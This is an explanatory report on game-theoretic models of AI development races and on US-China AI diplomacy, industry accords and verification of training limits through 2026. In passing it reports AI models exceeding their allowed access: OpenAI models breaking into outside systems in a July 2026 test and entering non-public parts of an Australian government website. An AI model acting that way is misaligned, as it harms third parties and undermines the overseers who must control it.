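Racing labs go faster than the common rule partly because they compete for a commercial prize. Each month that a lab finishes ahead of a rival multiplies its odds of winning the prize over that rival by $e^{\kappa}$, an increase of about 8% when κ (kappa) is 0.075. A lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. Labs also go faster because each counts only its own loss when it decides how fast to go, even though a catastrophe that starts at one lab destroys all three.

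Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it cuts $H$ by at least $r$, the monthly rate at which the labs discount later income. A racing lab demands a cut of at least

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where $N$ is the number of labs and π (pi) is the prize's share of the total value at stake for them. With $N = 3$, $r$ = 0.25% and π = 0.5, this comes to 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%, or 33 times what the common rule demands. The results for several scenarios are:

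| Scenario | Share for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule that may delay takeoff by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Capability research continues even at a share of 0.06%. Computing power grows nearly 2,900-fold in 69 months, so by the end each lab's capability research uses more computing power than the whole lab had at the start.

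In the model, requiring more safety work reduces risk much less if labs can still race. When all three labs must spend 25% of their computing power on safety but face no limit on racing, they raise the share they spend on capability from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%. The model probably exaggerates how much labs would speed up, because it leaves customers' payments out of the labs' goals, and real labs need that money to buy chips.

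Better safety research has a similar drawback, because labs respond to it by speeding up. In the model, if safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. With the labs speeding up, it falls only to 66%. Stafford and colleagues described this kind of risk compensation in 2022. Gan also expects that the White House Accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, because AI companies promised safety audits but each can still choose its own speed.

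### Which numbers are assumptions

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and set κ to the value that makes them choose that share. The model calculates how much slower the labs would go if they acted together and those inputs were right, so it cannot show that competition produces an 18-month takeoff.

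A lower starting risk makes the common rule less valuable. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the rule cuts it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The prize contest also explains less of the gap. Gan measured its contribution by removing the contest either before or after making each lab count the full danger of its own research. On average, the contest accounts for 44% of the gap at a starting risk of 25%, compared with 65% at a starting risk of 75%.

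The model also assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does, and it leaves out harm to anyone except the labs, as well as foreign competitors. A common rule for American labs could let Chinese labs catch up, so the 5.8% applies to a race in which every serious competitor follows the rule.

### When pausing becomes a state's best choice

Roussel and colleagues model two states that can each race to superintelligence or pause. There is a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winning state raced, and none if it paused. Since a state that pauses can still win, pausing here is closer to very careful development than to a halt.

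A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth $1 - W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, each state loses $C$. The last parameter is technological uncertainty, σ (sigma). The larger it is, the more the outcome depends on luck.

If two evenly matched states with $W = 1$ and σ = 0.2 both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5. If state A races while state B pauses, A wins 68% of the time, so racing is worth $0.68 \times (0.85 - 0.15C)$ to A. That is less than 0.5 once $C$ passes 0.76. If B races, A gets $0.425 - 0.15C$ by racing too and about $0.32 - 0.10C$ by pausing. Using unrounded values, pausing becomes better at $C = 2.16$. Above that level, each state does best to pause whatever the other does.

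| Cost of a catastrophe, $C$ | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 | −0.03 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma and the middle row is a stag hunt. In the bottom row, neither state has a reason to race. At $C = 2.16$, a catastrophe is only about twice as bad as a safe win is good. Anyone who expects human extinction would presumably put $C$ much higher.

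A lead changes the thresholds. Suppose one state would win 82% of the time if both acted alike. Once $C$ passes 0.15, that state does best to pause, whatever its rival does, but the trailing state keeps racing against a paused leader until $C$ passes 1.88. Between those values, the leader pauses, the trailing state races, and the chance of catastrophe is about 5%. This supports the argument that a lead allows a state to be careful, but the leader's caution doesn't remove the danger.

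Racing becomes more tempting when luck matters less. With evenly matched states and σ = 0.1, $C$ has to reach 8.9 before a state should pause against a racing rival. The model uses one number, 0.15, for both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. In reality, racing might add a lot of speed and little danger, or the reverse.

Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of $C$ are rising, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls and new government AI safety institutes. This evidence shows concern, but not that any government's $C$ has passed a threshold. Two of the seven researchers also work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

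### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, two states are close to deploying AGI and the winner takes everything. Let $V$ be the value of AGI, $I$ the cost of deploying it, $q$ the chance that it is safe, and $D$ the cost of a disaster to each state. The payoffs are

$$\text{deploy first: } qV - (1-q)D - I \qquad\quad \text{let the rival deploy: } -(1-q)D$$

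The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels when a state compares them. A state deploys whenever $qV$ is greater than $I$, however large $D$ is.

Suppose $V = 100$, $I = 10$, $q = 0.5$ and $D = 300$. Deploying first is worth 50 − 150 − 10 = −110. Letting the rival deploy is worth −150, so the state deploys even though it expects a loss. If $D$ is ten times as large, the payoffs are −1,460 and −1,500, and the state still deploys. The paper calls the values of $V$ at which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". When $D = 300$, the region runs from 20 to 320.

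Fear of disaster can make a state move faster. If the state thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 40% chance, deploying first gains it another 0.1 × $D$. That is 30 in the example, or 300 if $D$ is ten times as large. The people most worried about a catastrophe therefore have the strongest reason to hurry, if they also think their side is more careful. OpenAI's founders reasoned in a similar way about Google.

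This result assumes that the rival will deploy if the state does not. If the rival would also hold back, waiting would be worth 0 instead of −150, and the state would wait. The suicide region is therefore a stag hunt in which each player already expects the other to deploy. The paper defends the assumption on the grounds that it describes a race already under way. Even then, a government could change its view of its rival if it had good evidence that the rival had stopped.

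The paper proposes that the winner share AGI's value with the loser. In the example, states would wait as long as is best for both only if the loser received about 48% of that value. Another remedy is to make a developer post a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. To work fully, the deposit would have to be twice the loss one state would suffer in a global disaster, which the paper concedes is impossible. A smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

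### Keeping pace with safety

In the suicide region, a state makes one decision near the end of the race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed $g$, which is a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold, but once the more advanced firm passes it, a disaster can end both firms' profits.

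A firm's profit grows at a rate α (alpha) with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β (beta) with its rival's. Let λ now be the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would cost the firms as much as racing forever from the threshold. The result depends on two cutoffs:

- If λ is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the firms race, and they cannot keep up an arrangement to stay at the safety threshold.
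- If λ is between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- If λ is above $(1-g)\alpha$, keeping pace is stable and racing forever is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and $g$ = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety progresses faster, at $g$ = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Below the lower cutoff both firms prefer racing, because they gain more from faster growth than they lose from the danger. The firms count only their own profits, so everyone else could still be much worse off.

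Even when the risk is high, the leading firm may race forever if AI is already far beyond the safety threshold. It would give up too much growth while waiting for safety to catch up, and would still be exposed to disaster for a long time. A slowdown is therefore easier to sustain if it starts early.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide a new model until release can build a lead before its rival responds. With the same α and β, $g$ = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.6, firms can sustain restraint only if models stay hidden for less than about 0.09 units of time. At a hazard of 0.9, the limit is about 0.61. If the unit were a year, these limits would be about one month and seven months, though the settings are only illustrative. At a hazard of 1 or more, firms can sustain restraint however long models stay hidden.

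Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside labs, such as METR's, could shorten the delay. Their analysis assumes that a hidden AI model is harmless until its release. OpenAI's unreleased models broke into outside systems during a test in July 2026, so the analysis probably understates the danger of secrecy.

### More competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, they put a larger share into speed, which raises the risk. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, as in the suicide region. Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it competed,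 so it might as well try to win.

The critical size also matters for policy on computing power. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but with few competitors it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. In that case, limiting computing power could make AGI less safe. Governments that want fewer labs may therefore be working against governments that want labs to have less computing power.

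Gan also finds that risk rises with the number of labs, as Armstrong and colleagues usually did in 2013. The reason depends on how the dangers from different labs combine. If each new lab adds its own fixed danger, individual labs can slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. *AI Safety and Competition*, by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, describes an exception to the usual pattern. Firms may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments, so competition can produce too little deployment as well as too much.

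### Can one competitor's restraint help?

The models reach different conclusions about deterrence mainly because they differ on how much a competitor can reduce the danger by holding back. The more its own restraint reduces the risk, the more a large disaster deters it. In the suicide region, a competitor cannot reduce the danger at all, since its rival deploys an equally risky system anyway. In the evenly matched game of Roussel and colleagues, pausing against a racing rival cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 10%, because the careful state might still win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leader's capability creates danger, so only the leader can directly reduce it by pausing, which protects both firms.

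They also differ on how rivals respond. UChicago Harris reports that if a firm credibly commits to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds a weaker effect. If only one of three labs adopts the common rule's speed, the other two cut their capability research from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. If the prize were smaller compared with the rest of the labs' business, a slight slowdown by one lab would make the others speed up.

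Openness helps in some of these models and harms in others, depending on whether a competitor that learns it is behind can still catch up. Gan finds that labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set if they all published every capability finding immediately, because nobody could get ahead. Publishing late or holding some research back would bring back some of the racing, and foreign rivals could read the findings too. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, monitoring calms the early part of a race, but a trailing state that sees its rival about to win may rush out an unsafe system.

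### What a stronger dominance motive does

A stronger wish to win usually makes the race worse. In Gan's model, raising the prize from half of what is at stake to three-quarters increases the risk from 75% to 81%, and cutting it to a quarter lowers the risk to 49%. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues already assumes that firms see enormous value in being first. In the suicide region, a state that counts its rival's gain as an equal loss to itself starts to deploy when AGI is worth 10 instead of 20.

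In the game of Roussel and colleagues, the motive raises $W$. With evenly matched states and σ = 0.2, the $C$ at which pausing is best whatever the rival does rises from 1.22 to 2.16 as $W$ goes from 0.7 to 1. The game caps $W$ at 1, which excludes states that consider a rival's safe victory worse than getting nothing. If a state thought defeat was as bad as a catastrophe, $W$ would equal $1 + C$, and the state would race an evenly matched rival however large $C$ was. Such a state is like one with an enmity of 1 in the 2013 model.

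In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, mutual restraint becomes possible at lower levels of risk when each firm suffers more from its rival's capability, because the firms gain less from racing together. The parameter α measures how much a firm gains from its own capability, and β measures how much it suffers from its rival's. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, $g$ = 0.5 and α = 2, then raising β from 1 to 1.5 lowers the lower cutoff from 0.5 to 0.25 and leaves the upper one at 1. If α instead rises to 3 while β stays at 1, the cutoffs rise to 1 and 1.5 and restraint gets harder.

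A government that mainly wants to stop its rival from getting ahead may accept a mutual limit that a government seeking power for itself would reject. Unless the danger is very high, such a limit would last only if each side could see what the other was doing and respond in time.

### The missing measurements

Some of the missing numbers could be collected. Labs could disclose how long they keep their strongest models hidden. Researchers could estimate the commercial value of a head start by tracking how many customers switch when a rival releases a better model, though this would not measure its value to an army. The value of a head start matters a great deal in Gan's model, where halving κ lowers the risk from 75% to 49% and doubling it raises the risk to 81%.

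How much a month of delay improves safety is harder to measure. Gan relies on a judgement by the AI Futures Project that strict rules would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%, and treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause. Nobody has tried a 12-month pause, and OpenAI's longest pause in 2026 lasted two weeks. $C$ and $W$ depend on what leaders want and fear, which they may have reasons to misstate.

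Modellers can't estimate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe from past ones, so they have to rely on opinions. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5–10%, far below the 75% in the main scenario. Gan argues that the risk should be higher in a model that assumes a full-speed takeoff. If the starting risk were below about 12%, the labs in the model would use more than half their computing power for capability research even with no prize for arriving first, because the danger would be too small to deter them.

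## Agreements and attempts at restraint, 2023 to December 2026

Governments made many promises about AI between 2023 and December 2026, but none of the main ones limits how fast anyone may train a model or lets one state inspect another's data centres. The United States and China came closest to an agreement with each other in autumn 2026, but each published its own account of what they had agreed.

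### Promises about military AI

| | Who joined | What it asks for | What others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | More than 50 states, led by the United States, without China or Russia | Legal reviews, testing, trained staff and a way to switch systems off | Published policies |
| REAIM summits, 2023 to 2026 | About 60 states in 2023, including the United States and China, but only 35 in 2026, without either | General principles of responsible use | Published policies |
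| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | The United States and China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Almost nothing |
| China's governance plan, July 2025 | A Chinese proposal to all states | Shared standards, help for poorer countries and a world AI organisation | Public standards and membership |

None of these texts is legally binding. The United States launched the Political Declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. An early version of the declaration promised human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version left this out.

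The United States and China both endorsed a short call to action at The Hague. China declined to join a more detailed plan in Seoul in 2024, and both countries declined to sign the declaration in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The strongest military powers have become less willing to sign, and the change of American president was probably one reason.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Peru that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers only that decision, so an AI system could still interpret radar signals, warn a president of an attack and recommend a response. Neither country could check the other's compliance without seeing its launch systems, which no nuclear power would allow. But neither has much reason to cheat, because an AI system that started a nuclear war by mistake would also destroy the country using it.

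China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan three days after the Trump administration released its plan for AI dominance. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. China's plan gives the United Nations a large role and would give China more influence over technical standards. None of its 13 points deals specifically with military AI.

### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

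The UN General Assembly can only recommend rules for autonomous weapons. In December 2024 it voted 166–3 for more talks on the subject, with Russia among the opponents. A year later the United States joined Russia in voting against a similar resolution.

Binding rules on autonomous weapons could come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026, opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented the convention's review conference from starting treaty negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough.

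The members instead gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. This was some progress, because the group's earlier task was only to draft elements of an instrument. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the decision a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty.

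*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, reports that 98 states favour binding rules. JURIST describes the same 98 more cautiously, as supporting such rules or being open to negotiating them. These states could write a treaty elsewhere, as others did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty and would probably stay out of this one too.

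### The September dialogue and warning channel

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. Afterwards, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two countries would discuss the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

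American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI during trade talks shortly before the visit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling this the first such dialogue under the trade mechanism. Officials from the two countries had also met once in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI.

The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Each government published its own summary, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

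| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

President Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", whereas researchers use the term for systems far more capable than people. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House says both sides agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference could matter in a dispute over whether an accident with an ordinary model was serious enough to report.

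Neither text defines an incident. One possible example occurred in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics during an internal exercise. If the website had belonged to China's government, Chinese officials might have mistaken the intrusion for an American attack. A quick warning could have prevented that mistake, but only if OpenAI had noticed the intrusion, told the US government and persuaded officials to admit it to China.

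EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what a government should do after receiving a warning. Compliance would also be hard to check. China could discover a break-in on its own network and notice that no warning had come, but it would never learn of an accident that stayed inside an American lab.

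The two sides seem to have wanted different things from the November exchange. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected to discuss checks on advanced systems before their release and human authority over important decisions. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed deciding which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that failed to report one. It also called for a common definition of serious risk and for giving more countries a say. The reporting rules would make the channel far more useful, but the Chinese government has not officially adopted them as its position.

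There is no clear public evidence that the November exchange took place. On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson would not give a date, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) reported on 11 November that Bessent said the United States had begun work on a new round. On 17 November the governments still had not announced a date, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as due that month. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may be counting Trump and Xi's conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange.

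### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

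The Chinese account is less specific. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's proposal, not as an agreement, and does not mention military decisions. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry also recorded Trump's call for cooperation on super intelligence but described no specific safety mechanism.

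In an interview with NBC, Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" but said he and Xi "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Udinmwen wrote on 28 November that neither government had explained how the agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

The evidence for the promise about military action is therefore an American official's description of a conversation. China may well accept the promise, since the PLA's newspaper insists that AI cannot replace commanders. But other countries cannot easily hold China to a promise it has not published.

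Bessent's wording is also vague. "Any military decisions" would cover a single drone choosing a target, but "major" operations might not. An officer could approve an attack in the morning and let a thousand drones choose their own targets until evening. A human would have been involved in launching the operation, but the drones would be doing what Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare was meant to prevent.

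Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen the same day. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, in which the three leaders repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise talks on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI, though it could have extended the Biden-Xi promise on nuclear decisions to Russia.

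### New chip restrictions in the same week

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered chips that Chinese companies could not import but could use by renting computing power in foreign data centres. Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced AI chip that China could buy with a licence, though Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few.

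Bessent saw no conflict between the chip restrictions and the agreement. He said American labs had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, but that the rule on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition".

Bessent is right about the rule itself. A country can require an officer to approve an attack however many chips it has, and both countries benefit if neither starts a war by accident. The timing also gives his view some support, because Xi went ahead with the meeting after the new restrictions and still called for cooperation on AI safety. The uncertainty over the November exchange is weak evidence against his view, because China had declined to give a date weeks before the restrictions.

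But competition could make even this rule harder to keep. A missile flying at one kilometre a second covers 20 kilometres while an officer takes 20 seconds to approve a response. If one side thinks the other has automated its defences, it will want to avoid that delay too. Competition also discourages labs and governments from reporting accidents, because a report might reveal what an unreleased model can do.

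The talks also depend on the wider US-China relationship. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that, around the May summit, the United States eased some chip controls and China suspended controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November. Because the AI dialogue began inside the trade talks, a dispute over chips or minerals could interrupt it.

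Bessent can separate the agreement from the competition because the agreement requires so little of either side. His view does not hold for an agreement that would slow AI development, because the United States could not both keep as large a lead as possible and accept the same limit on training as China.

### The White House Accord

American labs made their own promises on 29 September, when Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

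1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and hacking that nobody asked for.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

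The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

If an outside auditor found that a lab's monitoring missed one in five unauthorised break-ins, the board committee would have to make sure the lab fixed the monitoring, but the accord would not require the lab to stop training in the meantime. Gan also expects no slowdown. Other labs might not hear about the problem, since Mascellino mentions no duty to publish the auditors' findings.

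The accord could still make careful work less of a commercial disadvantage, because all six companies promised the same checks. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Anthropic wants confidence in its competitors before it follows stricter rules, and credible audits could provide that. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI admitted in October and November could do part of the auditing. Chinese labs did not sign the accord, so it does not reassure American labs that are worried about them.

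### Britain's proposed compact

On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact". The proposal covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

The compact has no signatories yet. If its independent checks covered unreleased models, they would go well beyond anything the United States and China have agreed. The G20 includes both countries and Russia, but it works by consensus. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, so Britain may have to choose between a detailed text and American support.

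### Checking a limit on training

A limit on training would probably apply to computing power, because chips and electricity are easier to measure than a model's intelligence. Suppose two countries agreed not to use more than $10^{26}$ operations to train any model. An Nvidia H100 chip can carry out roughly $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach the limit in about 290 days, and 100,000 chips in about 29. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on large data centres, but would need to visit the largest more often than once a month.

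Checking would involve four main tasks:

1. **Counting chips.** Each country would declare its data centres, and inspectors would compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records.
2. **Finding undeclared sites.** Satellite images, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers could all help.
3. **Checking what the chips are doing.** In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. Inspectors could then compare a sample of these copies with the developer's own record of its training.
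4. **Responding to a breach.** The parties would need to agree beforehand who decides that a breach has occurred and what follows.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1% of a country's chips were secretly working on a forbidden model, a random check of 300 chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. This assumes that the owner cannot falsify the chips' records and has not left any chips out of the count.

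Some of the tools for verifying an agreement already exist. Satellites can find large data centres, export licences show where some American chips went, and METR's staff can examine unreleased work inside Anthropic. But the United States and China have no shared register of chips and no right to inspect each other's data centres. Nobody has shown on a large scale that chips can keep their records safe from a hostile government that owns the chips.

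Chip controls can make chips harder to count. Smugglers do not report where Nvidia's chips go, and American officials have no reliable sales records for the Chinese chips that replace them. A fixed limit on computing power would also weaken as training methods improved. If the computing power needed to train an equally capable model halved each year, a model at the limit today could be trained with a quarter of that power in two years.

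### Checking human control of weapons

A limit on military use is harder to check because it depends on software. A drone that waits for a person's approval before attacking might attack without it after an update. An inspector would need the records of attacks, which armed forces keep secret because they reveal targets and tactics. The US Senate committee's draft of June 2026 would have required targeting records, but for American officials, not for a foreign government.

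An officer who approves 500 targets in an hour has about seven seconds for each. Even complete records would show a human decision every time, although the officer might have done little more than press a button. A useful rule would have to specify what the officer must know and how much time they must have to decide.

### Do talks help the side that is behind?

Sceptics think talks mostly help the weaker competitor, which can propose a pause to gain time to catch up, learn from technical exchanges, and cheat while a more open rival keeps its promises. Their best example is the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons but provided no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it while secretly building a huge biological weapons programme.

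China is behind in frontier AI and often calls for cooperation on safety, which fits the sceptics' argument, but its behaviour over nuclear weapons does not. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks with the United States because its own arsenal is far smaller. A country that is behind may fear that a limit would keep it behind.

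The Cold War also shows that bitter rivals can make useful agreements while they compete. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their governments without giving up any weapons. In 1972 they limited their long-range missile launchers and relied largely on satellites to check each other. Under a 1987 treaty they destroyed a whole class of missiles. The Soviet Union, which had more of them, destroyed 1,846, and the United States destroyed 846. Each country also stationed inspectors at one of the other's missile sites.

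Missiles are easier to limit than AI because they have no civilian customers and nobody can copy one in minutes. The warning channel is closer to the 1963 direct line between Washington and Moscow, and the United States could use it without giving up its lead. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal no sensitive details, which would also reduce what a weaker rival could learn. But a limit on training without inspections would have the same weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention, which also lacks them.
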